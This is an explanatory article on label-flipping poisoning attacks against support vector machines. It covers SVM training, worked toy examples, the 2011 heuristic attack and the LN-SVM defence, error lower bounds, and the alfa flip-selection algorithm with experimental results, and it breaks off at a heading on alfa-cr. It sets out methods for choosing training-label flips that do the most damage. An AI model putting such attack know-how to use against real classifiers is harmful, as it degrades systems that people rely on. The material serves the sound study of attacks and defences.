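# Label-flipping attacks on support vector machines, and why they are studied less than evasion attacks

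## Support vector machines, label flips and evasion: the basic concepts

A label-flipping attack changes labels in the data used to train a machine-learning model, so that the trained model makes mistakes. The usual example is a spam filter, which learns from messages that people have marked as spam or legitimate. A spammer who can mislabel some of those messages can spoil the filter without writing any new ones. An evasion attack happens after training, when the spammer rewords a message until it gets past the filter.

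Researchers have tried both label flips and evasion on the support vector machine (SVM), a method from the early 1990s for sorting inputs into two classes. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov began the work on label flips in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (2011), but evasion has drawn far more attention since. NIST (2025), the United States standards agency, credits the discovery of evasion attacks with significant growth in the field of attacks on machine learning over the past decade. In *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, first published in 2015, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2022) knew of only two earlier studies of SVMs under adversarial labels, both from their own circle. Part of the reason may be that the mathematics is much less convenient for label flips than for evasion.

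### How an SVM learns from labels

The training data are n pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ). Each xᵢ is an input, a list of numbers such as word counts, and each yᵢ is its label, either −1 or +1. A linear SVM computes f(x) = wᵀx + b, where the vector w holds one weight per feature and b is a constant. If f(x) is zero or more, the prediction is positive; otherwise it is negative. Training means choosing w and b to minimise

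½||w||² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ)).

This is the primal form of the problem. Reducing the first term widens the margin, which is the region between the surfaces f(x) = 1 and f(x) = −1 and has width 2/||w||. The second term adds up the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), over the training points. The loss is zero for points on the correct side of the boundary and outside the margin, and positive for points inside the margin. On the wrong side of the boundary, it grows linearly with |f(x)|, without limit. The constant C sets how much these violations weigh against the width of the margin.

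The hinge loss is a substitute for the number of wrong predictions, which is what matters in practice but jumps as the boundary moves. The hinge loss is convex and therefore easy to minimise. However, a single mislabelled point far from the boundary can add more to the loss than several mild errors close to it, and an attacker can exploit this.

The same problem has a second form, the dual, which gives each training point its own weight αᵢ:

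minimise ½ αᵀQα − Σ αᵢ, subject to 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C and Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0, where Qᵢⱼ = yᵢyⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The decision function then becomes f(x) = Σ αᵢyᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + b, where the kernel k measures how similar two inputs are. Setting k(x, z) = xᵀz gives the linear SVM again. Other kernels give curved boundaries, because they amount to inner products in a larger space that nobody has to construct explicitly. The common choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, k(x, z) = exp(−γ||x − z||²), which is near 1 for inputs close together and near 0 for inputs far apart; γ controls how fast it falls with distance. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) uses a variant without the constant b, which removes the condition Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0.

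Biggio, Nelson and Laskov's *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) describes three groups of training points, distinguished by their dual variables α. Reserve points, or reserve vectors, have α = 0. They lie on the correct side beyond the margin, with y f(x) above 1, and contribute nothing to f. Margin support vectors have α strictly between 0 and C and lie exactly on the edge of the margin, where y f(x) = 1. Error support vectors have α = C and, except in ties, y f(x) below 1, so they include points that the SVM classifies correctly but that lie inside the margin.

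Deleting a reserve vector and retraining produces the same classifier, but flipping its label can change the classifier. Under the old classifier, a flipped point with original label y has a hinge loss of 1 + y f(x), which is always more than 2 for a reserve vector. The further the point lay on its correct side, the larger the loss from its false label, and the more there is to gain in retraining from moving the boundary.

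A flip also changes the dual in several places. It reverses the signs of the off-diagonal entries in one row and one column of Q, changes the balance condition Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0, and reverses the sign of the point's own term in f. All the other dual variables may shift in response, but the cap at C limits the weight of any one point, whether its label is true or false.

### What the attacker changes, when, and with what knowledge

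NIST divides a predictive model's life into a training stage and a deployment stage, when the finished model receives new, unlabeled inputs. Data poisoning is any attack through the training data, whether the attacker adds examples or modifies existing ones. Sabanayagam and colleagues define label flipping as poisoning that corrupts some of the labels but leaves the inputs unchanged. NIST uses the term slightly more broadly, to include newly created examples with wrong labels.

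Conversely, the attacker in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) adds points whose labels are fixed in advance and optimises only their features. Poisoning in which the attacker has no control over labels is called clean-label poisoning. NIST's example is malware detection, where attackers can submit files to a threat-intelligence platform but antivirus software or another outside process assigns the labels.

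Xiao and colleagues give examples of how an attacker could change labels. In collaborative spam filtering, an attacker may hold an ordinary account on the protected mail system and label his own messages as he likes. PDFRate, an online detector of malicious PDF files, asked users to validate its decisions and could learn from their answers. Operators of websites that sell fake social-media activity can pollute the data others use to try to build a detector, because the data come from those websites.

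An evasion attacker needs none of this access. He alters an input at deployment, usually by as little as possible, and the trained model misclassifies it. The altered input is an adversarial example. (Backdoor attacks combine the two stages: the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later shows the same pattern to the model. They are a separate subject.)

Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data, the type of model and its settings. Few real attackers know this much, but *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, defends the assumption as a worst-case analysis that is especially useful for testing defences. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs to the model and observe the answers.

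Terminology varies for a common case between these, in which an attacker collects data resembling the victim's, trains a surrogate model on it, works out an attack against the surrogate and hopes that the attack transfers to the victim's model. Cinà and colleagues note that researchers generally call this black-box even though it requires partial knowledge of the data or the model. NIST would classify much of it as gray-box.

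A label flipper acts before the classifier is trained, so he cannot read off its parameters as an evasion attacker with white-box access can. He has to predict how his flips will change the classifier, and for that he needs the training set and the learning algorithm. NIST lists label flipping as a simple black-box strategy, which is true of flipping labels without much calculation, and adds that it may take a large percentage of poisoned samples to do general damage. Choosing the flips well requires more knowledge. Xiao and colleagues assume that their attacker knows the system and its training data perfectly, and that every label is equally hard to flip.

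Attacks also differ in their goals. An indiscriminate attack aims to raise the overall error. Security engineers class it as a violation of availability, because a filter that makes enough errors is no more useful than having no filter. A targeted attack aims to change the prediction for one chosen input or a small set of them, while the rest of the system works normally. In writing on evasion, "targeted" can also mean that the attacker chooses which wrong class the model predicts, as well as the input. This makes no difference with two classes, because there is only one wrong class for each input.

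### Label flipping as a problem inside a problem

Suppose the attacker may flip at most L labels. Write y for the original labels and z for the labels after the attack. Xiao and colleagues state the attacker's task as follows:

choose z to maximise ½||w||² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f_z(xᵢ)),

where f_z (with its weights w) is the SVM that results from training on the pairs (xᵢ, zᵢ), and z differs from y in at most L places.

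The classifier is trained only on the labels z, but the attacker measures its loss against the original labels y, because he wants it to be wrong about the truth, not merely to fit the false labels badly. Ideally he would maximise the error on future inputs, but neither he nor the defender knows their distribution, so he uses the loss on the original training labels instead. Since yᵢzᵢ is 1 for an untouched label and −1 for a flipped one, the number of flips is ½ Σ (1 − yᵢzᵢ), a form that is convenient in later work on certificates.

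This is a bilevel problem because the attacker can evaluate a choice of labels only by training an SVM on it. Training one SVM is easy because the problem is convex, but there are too many choices of labels to try them all. With 200 training points and a budget of 20 flips, as in one of Xiao and colleagues' experiments, there are about 1.6 × 10²⁷ ways to use the full budget, and each requires training a separate SVM. They describe the task as NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every instance efficiently, so they use heuristics, which look for damaging flips but don't guarantee finding the worst.

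Poisoning in general has this structure. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) treats even the simpler poisoning methods as heuristic approaches to a bilevel problem. An attacker who adjusts the features of a poisoned point can often change them a little at a time, following the slope of his objective. But a label has only two values, so he has no slope to follow unless he first treats labels as if they could take values in between.

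The targeted version replaces the sum of losses with a single prediction. For a chosen test input t, the attacker looks for a z within the budget that makes f_z(t) differ in sign from the clean SVM's prediction. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) addresses the inverse problem of finding the fewest flips that would change the prediction at t.

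### Four points on a line

Four training points with one feature each are enough to show the mechanism. The points −2 and −1 are labelled negative, 1 and 2 are labelled positive, and C = 10.

The clean SVM is f(x) = x, with its boundary at 0. The points −1 and 1 lie on the edges of the margin and have α = ½ each, and −2 and 2 are reserve vectors. No point has hinge loss, so the training objective is ½w² = ½.

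Flipping the label of −1 to positive changes the labels, in order, to −, +, +, +. A single cut between −2 and −1 still separates the classes, and the margin is widest when the cut is halfway between those points. Retraining therefore gives the SVM f(x) = 2x + 3, which equals −1 at −2 and 1 at −1, with its boundary at −1.5. By the original labels, this SVM misclassifies one of the four points, −1.

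Suppose the attacker flips −2 instead. The labels become +, −, +, +, and no single cut can separate them. Under the old rule f(x) = x, the flipped point would have a hinge loss of 3, for a total of ½ + 10 × 3 = 30.5. The solution with the lowest total is w = 0, b = 1, which makes the function 1 everywhere. Only −1 then incurs a loss, and the total is 10 × 2 = 20. Dual weights of 20/3, 10, 10/3 and 0 on the four points, from left to right, satisfy all the optimality conditions, so no solution has a lower total. This SVM predicts positive for every input and so misclassifies two of the four original points.

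With L = 1, the most damaging attack is to flip the label of −2 or, by symmetry, of 2, which causes 2 errors. Flipping one of the four labels at random would cause 1.5 errors on average. This gap, though small in this example, is the difference between random and adversarial label noise.

Two flips give a stranger result.

| Labels flipped | Learned f(x) | Predicts positive for | Original points wrong | Attacker's objective |
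|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | x | x ≥ 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 2x + 3 | x ≥ −1.5 | 1 | 22 |
| −2 | 1 | every x | 2 | 40 |
| −1 and 1 | x/2 | x ≥ 0 | 0 | 10.125 |
| −2 and 2 | −x/2 | x ≤ 0 | 4 | 70.125 |

Flipping the label of −1 alone causes an error, and so does flipping the label of 1 alone, but flipping both causes none because the two false labels pull the boundary in opposite directions and it ends up back at 0. Flipping the labels of −2 and 2 together reverses the classifier's predictions. Because flips can cancel each other out, the attacker cannot simply score each flip separately and take the top L.

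The example also bears on a disagreement about which points are worth flipping. One of Xiao and colleagues' heuristics prefers reserve vectors. In *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025) instead choose the training points with the largest dual variables, arguing that these define the boundary and that false labels far from it are easy to spot. In the example, the largest dual variables belong to −1 and 1, the pair whose flips cancel, and flipping the reserve vectors does all the serious damage. But the example is too small to settle the disagreement, because each flipped label is a quarter of the data. In a set of thousands, a single false label far from the boundary would be outnumbered by correctly labelled neighbours, and its dual variable could not exceed C.

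The value of C also affects the result. After the flip of −1, the two points nearest the new boundary need α = 2 each, which C = 10 allows. C = 1 caps α below that value, so the slope is 1 rather than 2, and every boundary from −2 to −1 gives the same training objective. The flip of −2 produces the constant classifier for any C above zero, so a smaller C does not protect against it.

In an evasion attack, by comparison, the attacker leaves the training data alone and alters inputs to the clean SVM. For example, f(x) = x correctly classifies an input at −1 as negative, but if the attacker moves that input by 1.1, to 0.1, the prediction becomes positive. This doesn't change f, so the SVM still classifies all unaltered inputs correctly, including any others at −1. To get another negative input classified as positive, the attacker must move that one too. For a linear SVM, the distance from an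 input to the boundary is |f(x)|/||w||, so an input at −2 is twice as far from the boundary as one at −1.

Evasion has no inner training problem because f is fixed. The attacker looks for a change δ, within the allowed limit, that gives f(x + δ) the opposite sign from f(x). For kernels such as the RBF, the attacker can follow the gradient of f but may get stuck before reaching the decision boundary.

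A label flip can change the predictions for inputs that the attacker never modifies. Flipping the label of −1 changes the prediction from negative to positive for every input from −1.5 up to 0, and flipping the label of −2 does so for every negative input. Bal and colleagues write that, for SVMs in general, evasion mainly threatens inputs near the boundary, while false labels can disturb predictions both near it and far from it. But as Sabanayagam and colleagues point out, the defender normally trains once, so a label-flipping attacker must use one set of flips against all the test inputs, whereas an evasion attacker can tailor a change to each. If the label-flipping attacker wants −1.7 classified as positive, flipping −1 doesn't help, because the boundary moves only to −1.5. Flipping −2 works, but the classifier then labels everything positive, which the defender is rather likely to notice.

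## The first attack and the first defence: Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2011

By 2011 SVMs had a good record in ordinary classification, but few people had examined how they perform in spam filtering or intrusion detection, where someone has a reason to tamper with the data. *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* considers an adversary who controls some of the training data and wants to subvert the learning. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, who called their work a preliminary investigation, showed that such an adversary can succeed and proposed a small change to the SVM to make it more robust.

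### Choosing which labels to flip

The attack tries many sets of flips, trains an SVM on each and keeps the set that gives the highest test error. Since there are far too many possible sets to try, most of the work lies in proposing good candidates. Xiao and colleagues, who later reused this part of the method, set out the steps:

1. Train an SVM on the clean data. For each training point, record its dual variable αᵢ and sᵢ = yᵢf(xᵢ), which is large when the SVM classifies the point correctly and with room to spare. Divide every sᵢ by the largest one.
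2. Make up a random SVM by drawing its dual variables and its constant b from a uniform distribution. Compute qᵢ = yᵢf_rnd(xᵢ), where f_rnd is the random SVM's decision function, and scale the qᵢ in the same way.
3. Give each point the score vᵢ = αᵢ/C − β₁sᵢ − β₂qᵢ, and flip the labels of the L points with the lowest scores.
4. Train an SVM on the flipped labels and measure its error.
5. Go back to step 2 with a new random SVM. After a fixed number of rounds, return the most damaging set.

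Biggio, Nelson and Laskov suggested setting both β₁ and β₂ to 0.1, which had given reasonable results on several datasets. With those values the first term dominates, because it runs from 0 for a reserve vector to 1 for an error support vector, while the other two usually shift the score by 0.1 or less. So the attack flips reserve vectors first, starting with those the clean SVM classifies most confidently. The attack targets them because a reserve vector with a false label will probably become a margin or error support vector after retraining, which draws the boundary towards it.

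The random SVM keeps the flips from cancelling each other out. It correctly classifies points with a high qᵢ, so flipping their labels makes its predictions for them wrong. When the attacker flips several such points in both classes, the false labels all push the retrained boundary away from the same random boundary. Some random boundaries will be useless for this purpose, so the attacker repeats the procedure.

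In the four-point example, suppose C = 10 and the random SVM is 3x. The outer points, −2 and 2, have α = 0 and the highest possible values of s and q, so each scores 0 − 0.1 − 0.1 = −0.2. The inner points, −1 and 1, each score 0.05 − 0.05 − 0.05 = −0.05. With a budget of two flips, the attack picks −2 and 2, the pair whose flipped labels reverse the classifier and make it get all four points wrong.

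The best evidence for the heuristic on real data comes from its revised version, alfa-tilt, which chooses among the candidate sets by how far they rotate the boundary. When Xiao and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels this way, the SVM's error rate rose to close to 50%, while random flips barely raised it to 30%.

### The defence: correcting the kernel matrix

The defence, LN-SVM (LN for label noise), assumes that each label flips independently with probability μ. The SVM receives the label zᵢ = εᵢyᵢ, where εᵢ is −1 if the label has flipped and +1 if it hasn't. The average value of εᵢ is (1 − μ) − μ = 1 − 2μ.

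Labels enter the dual problem mainly through the matrix Q, whose entries are now

Qᵢⱼ = zᵢzⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) = εᵢεⱼ yᵢyⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Because the flips are independent, the average of εᵢεⱼ for two different points is (1 − 2μ)². On the diagonal, εᵢ² is always 1. In expectation, label noise therefore multiplies the off-diagonal entries of Q by (1 − 2μ)² and leaves the diagonal unchanged. LN-SVM applies the same factor to the off-diagonal entries during training and solves the usual problem, which stays convex. The defender has to guess μ. The factor is 0.8² = 0.64 for μ = 0.1 and zero for μ = 0.5, when labels carry no information.

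It helps to write out what the SVM now minimises, for μ = 0.1:

½ · 0.64 αᵀQα + ½ · 0.36 Σ k(xᵢ, xᵢ) αᵢ² − Σ αᵢ.

The middle term is new, and it penalises the square of each dual variable. With an RBF kernel, k(x, x) is 1 for every point, so one point with a weight of 10 adds 100 to the sum of squares, while ten points with a weight of 1 add only 10. The penalty for a given total weight is therefore smaller when the weight is spread over many points. Shrinking the other points' contributions also spreads the weight. A point remains a reserve vector only as long as the other points place it beyond the margin. Once their contributions shrink to 0.64 of what they were, some reserve vectors no longer clear the margin and take on weight of their own. The boundary then depends on more of the data, so a single false label has less influence on it.

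LN-SVM has drawbacks even if nobody attacks. It produces more support vectors, so every prediction requires more kernel evaluations. And where the correct boundary depends on a few points, LN-SVM gives those points too little weight.

Both the benefit and the price show up when LN-SVM, with μ = 0.1, C = 10 and a linear kernel, learns from the four points. (New inputs get the shrunken similarities too, since they are never identical with a training point.)

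| Labels flipped | Errors, ordinary SVM | LN-SVM's f(x), rounded | Errors, LN-SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.78x | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.52x + 1.23 | 2 |
| −2 | 2 | 0.45x + 0.21 | 0 |
| −1 and 1 | 0 | −0.22x | 4 |
| −2 and 2 | 4 | 0.22x | 0 |

LN-SVM completely undoes the two attacks that did the most damage to the ordinary SVM. When one label is flipped at random, it reduces the average number of errors from 1.5 to 1. But an attacker who knows about the defence can flip the inner points instead. Flips that cancelled each other out in the ordinary SVM then reverse the classifier, and the worst case is the same as before, with two errors from one flip and four from two.

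The row for −1 also shows that LN-SVM can do worse than the ordinary SVM on clean data. Suppose that −1 really is positive, so no label has been flipped. The ordinary SVM learns 2x + 3 and classifies all four points correctly, whereas LN-SVM classifies all four as positive and gets −2 wrong.

The swap between inner and outer points is partly an effect of the linear kernel, for which k(x, x) = x², so the penalty on an outer point is four times as heavy as on an inner one. An RBF kernel would penalise them equally, and such a neat swap is unlikely on a real dataset. But the underlying weakness is general, because LN-SVM applies the same factor to every pair of points, whichever labels the attacker has chosen.

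A pair changes sign when exactly one of its two points has a false label. If an attacker flips 20 labels out of 200, that happens to 20 × 180 = 3,600 of the 19,900 pairs, or 18.1%, no matter which 20 he picks. The average of εᵢεⱼ over all pairs is therefore 0.638, very near the 0.64 that LN-SVM assumes. So the defender can have the average right and still lose, because the attacker decides which pairs change sign. Two mislabelled points also keep the correct sign between them, so a cluster of false labels is as internally consistent as a cluster of true ones. Large clusters of this kind are rare under independent noise, but an attacker can make one on purpose.

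### How much error must label noise cause?

Learning theory gives lower bounds on the error of every possible learning algorithm, which limit how well LN-SVM or any other defence could do. Xiao and colleagues quote two such bounds for a fraction η of flipped labels, η/(1 − η) for stochastic noise and 2η for adversarial noise. At η = 0.1 these are 11.1% and 20%. The second bound is correct for label flipping, but the first applies to another kind of noise.

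Random label noise puts no such floor on the error, because with enough data the errors in the labels average out. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) recounts that many efficient algorithms can be modified to reach arbitrarily high accuracy under random flips, at any noise rate bounded away from one half.

The bound η/(1 − η) is for malicious noise, in which each training example is clean with probability 1 − η, and with probability η an adversary replaces it with any input and label he chooses. The examples he replaces are selected at random, which may be why Xiao and colleagues called this noise stochastic. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* states that no algorithm can guarantee an error of ε or less on a nontrivial problem once the malicious noise rate reaches ε/(1 + ε). Solving η = ε/(1 + ε) for ε gives the bound η/(1 − η).

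The figure of 2η goes back to *PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002). PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the standard theoretical model of learning from examples. The adversary in this paper sees a clean sample and then corrupts a fraction η of it however he likes. He is stronger than a label-flipping adversary because he can also change the inputs. But *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) restates the result for an adversary who can change only labels, and the bound is still 2η.

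The proof uses two candidate rules that agree everywhere except on a single input x*, which makes up a fraction 2η of the data. With η = 0.1 and 1,000 examples, about 200 are copies of x*, all with the same true label. The adversary flips the labels of 100 of them. Whichever rule is true, the training data then contains 100 positive and 100 negative copies of x*, so the learner cannot tell the rules apart. If it always gives x* the same label, it will be wrong under one of the two rules, and its error rate on future inputs will be 20%.

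The same construction gives the malicious bound. The adversary supplies 100 of the 1,000 examples, all copies of x* with the false label. They cancel 100 true copies among the 900 clean examples, so x* can have a probability of at most 100/900, or 11.1%. A flip does more damage than an added example because it removes a true label as well as adding a false one.

Both bounds assume that the learner gives one fixed answer for each input. Blanc shows that a learner allowed to randomise can do better. If it tosses a coin at x*, it is wrong there only half the time. He proves that randomising lowers the optimal error under label-only noise from 2η to η for every class of rules with finite complexity, and that it also halves the bound for malicious noise. He also finds that a learner can get about the same improvement without randomising when no single input makes up much of the data.

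The lower bound means that there is some problem on which every learner does at least this badly. Learners may do better on a real dataset, so the bound doesn't predict how an SVM will perform. There is also an upper bound for a learner that picks the rule with the fewest training mistakes. It can keep its error to about 2η if one of its candidate rules is perfect and it has enough data. That guarantee doesn't cover an SVM, which minimises the hinge loss instead.

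### The 2012 paper is about injected points

A year later the same three authors published *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, in which the attacker adds a new point to the training data instead of changing existing labels. He fixes the point's label at the start, then looks for the features that make it most harmful. The paper is easy to mistake for the first study of label flipping, because they call it the first step in analysing the security of SVMs against attacks on training data and don't cite their 2011 paper.

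The attack starts with a label flip. The attacker copies a point from the class he wants to harm, gives the copy the opposite label and adds it to the training set. He then moves the copy step by step in the direction that most increases the SVM's hinge loss on a validation set he has collected. To find that direction, he needs to know how the trained SVM changes when the point moves slightly. He can calculate this from the optimality conditions of the dual problem, as long as no training point switches between being a reserve, margin or error vector. He therefore takes small steps and updates the SVM after each. If the added point becomes a reserve vector, its dual variable is zero, so the gradient vanishes and the attack stalls.

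The experiments used a linear SVM with C = 1, trained on 100 images of handwritten digits from MNIST for each of three tasks: 7 against 1, 9 against 8, and 4 against 0. In the runs shown, adding one attack image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The attack visibly changed the images. For instance, it straightened the lower part of a 7 labelled 1 until it looked more like a 1.

These runs also allow a comparison with label flipping, because the added image starts as a randomly chosen digit with a false label. The error was much lower at that stage than after the attacker had adjusted the pixels, so in this setting the choice of features mattered much more than the false label alone. The sample was small, however. When Biggio, Nelson and Laskov repeated the experiment over many random training sets, the results varied widely, though the average error rose steadily as they added more points.

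The 2012 attacker still needs his new point to enter the training set with the label he wants. The paper acknowledges that this may fail when trusted people do the labelling. A spammer who can send any message he likes to a filter's users still can't make them mark it as legitimate.

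## Searching for the most damaging flips: four algorithms, 2012 to 2015

The 2011 attack scored training points with a heuristic and tried the resulting sets of flips one at a time. A year later, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), a group in Munich, started instead from the attacker's optimisation problem. In *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, they replaced that problem with an easier one and derived an attack from it called alfa. All three then joined Biggio, Nelson and Roli for the 2015 paper, where they restated alfa, revised the 2011 heuristic as alfa-tilt and added two new attacks, alfa-cr and correlated clusters.

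### Why nobody tries every set of flips

The attacker must choose which L of n labels to flip, and has to train an SVM to find out how much damage any one subset does. With 300 training points and 20 flips, there are more than 7 × 10³⁰ subsets. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert started an exhaustive search of this size on a 12-core workstation and gave up after a month. Even if each core had trained a thousand SVMs a second, the search would have taken about 2 × 10¹⁹ years.

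Ranking flips by the harm each would do alone doesn't reliably find the most damaging set, because flips can cancel each other out, as they did in the four-point example. The convexity of SVM training doesn't help much either, because training lowers a loss that the attacker wants to raise. He therefore cannot simply merge the two levels of the problem, attack and training, into one.

The 2015 paper describes the problem as NP-hard, and the 2012 paper cites a known result that even the simplest bilevel problems, those with linear objectives, are NP-hard. Neither paper proves that finding the most damaging label flips against an SVM is NP-hard. A proof would make little practical difference to an attacker who would have to train 7 × 10³⁰ SVMs to try every set of flips.

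### alfa: merging the two problems

alfa removes the conflict by changing the attacker's goal. In the original problem, he wants an SVM that does badly on the true labels. In the substitute, he wants false labels that the old SVM fits badly and the new SVM fits well. Write h(m) = max(0, 1 − m) for the hinge loss, f_y for the SVM trained on the true labels y, and f for the new SVM, with weights w. The attacker's task is then to

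minimise ½||w||² + C Σ h(zᵢ f(xᵢ)) − C Σ h(zᵢ f_y(xᵢ))

over both z and f, with at most L flips.

The first two terms are what the defender minimises when he trains on the labels z. For any z, the best f is therefore the SVM that the defender would train. So the attacker can minimise over z and f together, without solving the inner training problem separately. The last term involves only the old SVM, so the attacker can compute it for every point in advance.

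The price is that the new objective no longer measures the damage. Here are its values for some of the flips in the four-point example, with C = 10:

| Labels flipped | Substitute (attacker wants it low) | Original objective (attacker wants it high) | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −18 | 22 | 1 |
| −2 | −10 | 40 | 2 |
| −2 and −1 | −50 | 40 | 2 |
| −2 and 2 | −29.9 | 70.1 | 4 |

With one flip, the substitute is lowest for flipping −1, although flipping −2 does more harm. With two flips, it is lowest for flipping −2 and −1, the whole negative class, because an SVM can fit four positive labels perfectly. Its value is much higher for the pair that reverses the classifier. An attacker who minimized the substitute exactly would miss the most damaging attack at both budgets.

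alfa doesn't solve it exactly. The substitute still contains a yes-or-no choice for every label, so Xiao, Xiao and Eckert give each point a flip indicator pᵢ, 0 for a true label and 1 for a flipped one, and allow it to take any value in between. Let aᵢ be the change in the point's hinge loss from the old SVM to the new one if the label stays true, and dᵢ the same change if the attacker flips it. The objective becomes

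½||w||² + C Σ [(1 − pᵢ) aᵢ + pᵢ dᵢ].

Minimising this over everything at once is still hard, but either half is easy once the attacker holds the other half still:

1. For a given SVM, every aᵢ and dᵢ is a known number, and choosing the pᵢ is a linear program.
2. For given pᵢ, choosing the SVM is a quadratic program. It amounts to ordinary SVM training on a doubled dataset, in which each point appears once with its true label, at weight 1 − pᵢ, and once with the false label, at weight pᵢ.

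alfa alternates between the two steps until nothing changes, then flips the L labels with the largest pᵢ.

When every flip uses the same amount of the budget, the attacker can solve the linear program by sorting. Moving pᵢ from 0 to 1 changes the sum by dᵢ − aᵢ, so the attacker sets pᵢ = 1 for the L points where this difference is most negative, and no pᵢ needs to be a fraction. If flips used different amounts, the attacker would rank the points by the reduction in the sum per unit of budget, and pᵢ could be a fraction for the point where the budget runs out.

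### One linear step on the four points

alfa starts by setting all the losses of the new SVM to zero, as if it would fit any labels perfectly. Then dᵢ − aᵢ is −3 for the outer points and −2 for the inner ones, and an attacker with one flip chooses −2 or 2. In general, this first step picks the points that the old SVM classifies correctly with the most room to spare. alfa's opening guess is therefore more or less the crude strategy of flipping the points furthest from the boundary, and any advantage over that strategy has to come from the later rounds.

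Suppose the first step picks −2. The quadratic step trains on the labels +, −, +, + and returns the constant classifier f(x) = 1. The next linear step uses these losses:

| Point | Old SVM's loss: true / flipped label | New SVM's loss: true / flipped label | aᵢ | dᵢ | dᵢ − aᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 / 3 | 2 / 0 | 2 | −3 | −5 |
| −1 | 0 / 2 | 2 / 0 | 2 | −2 | −4 |
| 1 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
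| 2 | 0 / 3 | 0 / 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The point −2 again has the lowest difference, so alfa stops there. This is the most damaging single flip, but alfa found it only because it failed to minimise its own objective, which is lower for −1. The same thing happens with two flips. The first step picks −2 and 2, and the new SVM is −x/2. The differences are then −5, −3, −3 and −5, so alfa stops at −2 and 2, the pair that reverses the classifier.

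The result depends a good deal on the starting point. If the attacker had begun with one flip and then raised the budget to two, the linear step in the table would have chosen −2 and −1, and alfa would have stopped there, with two errors instead of four. Neither step can raise the objective, so the alternation converges, but it may converge to any point that neither step alone can improve.

### What alfa did to SVMs in 2012

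alfa usually converged in 5 to 10 rounds. On 300 training points, an unoptimised MATLAB program took about 3 seconds.

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert compared it with three simple strategies. Random flipping stands for ordinary label noise. Nearest-first flips the points closest to the boundary, like a careless person who gets the difficult cases wrong. Furthest-first flips the points furthest from the boundary, like a malicious person who mislabels the obvious ones. The first test used two artificial datasets in two dimensions, one with a straight boundary between the classes and one with a parabolic boundary. Each strategy flipped 20 of 100 training labels, and Xiao, Xiao and Eckert measured the error on 800 further points:

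| Test error (%) | Straight, linear SVM | Straight, RBF SVM | Parabolic, linear SVM | Parabolic, RBF SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flips | 1.8 | 3.2 | 23.5 | 5.1 |
| Random | 1.9 | 4.0 | 28.8 | 9.4 |
| Nearest-first | 6.9 | 3.5 | 29.2 | 10.1 |
| Furthest-first | 9.5 | 26.5 | 40.5 | 12.9 |
| alfa | 21.8 | 32.4 | 48.0 | 40.8 |

alfa did the most damage in all four cases. The paper concludes that random flips hardly change the error. That is fair for the straight boundary, but on the parabolic data they nearly doubled the error of the RBF SVM.

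The second test used ten real datasets, each with 200 training points and 800 test points, and averaged the results over 60 repetitions. Half the test points belonged to each class, so guessing would give an error of 50%, which the paper treats as the attacker's target. On many of the datasets, alfa raised the RBF SVM's error to 50% with only 20 flips. Furthest-first sometimes pushed the error above 50% when it made many flips. The paper considers this a weakness, because a classifier that is usually wrong becomes useful again once someone reverses its answers, but a defender who hasn't noticed the problem is still worse off with 60% error than with 50%.

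The paper also lists the percentage of labels that each strategy had to flip before the error reached 50%. Averaged over the ten datasets, for training sets of 200, the figures are:

| Labels flipped to reach 50% error (%) | Random | Nearest-first | Furthest-first | alfa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 41.6 | 70.8 | 27.5 | 27.3 |
| RBF SVM | 26.9 | 62.9 | 17.2 | 11.0 |

Against linear SVMs, alfa's optimisation gained almost nothing over sorting points by distance (furthest-first). There were 30 comparisons for each kernel, counting training sets of 100, 200 and 300 separately. With the linear kernel, alfa needed the fewest flips in 14 comparisons and tied for the fewest in 2. Furthest-first needed the fewest in 12, and random flipping in the other 2, both on the dna dataset. With the RBF kernel, alfa needed the fewest in all 30.

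A weak SVM may explain some of the alarming RBF figures. On the covtype dataset with 100 training points, alfa had to flip 1.4% of the labels to reduce the SVM to guessing, and random flipping needed only 2.5%. An SVM that two or three random flips can reduce to guessing was probably close to guessing already. This may be partly because the experiments fixed the weight on training errors at 1 for every dataset instead of tuning it.

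Training set size also matters. With the RBF kernel, the average share of labels that alfa needs to flip rises from 8.0% at 100 training points to 11.0% at 200 and 12.6% at 300. With the linear kernel, it falls slightly, from 29.5% to 26.0%. Small training sets therefore make the RBF SVM look more fragile than it would be with more data, though three sizes are too few to show where the rise would stop.

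Xiao, Xiao and Eckert also adapted alfa to attack LN-SVM, the defence from 2011. They report, without giving numbers, that LN-SVM resisted random flips but still performed much worse under alfa. *Infinity-norm Support Vector Machines against Adversarial Label Contamination* (2017), by Demontis, Biggio and colleagues, gives numbers for a related attack, alfa-tilt. In a two-dimensional toy problem, flipping 18 of 60 training labels raised the ordinary SVM's error from 3% to 60%, and LN-SVM's from 5% to 48%.

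### alfa-cr: labels that change gradually

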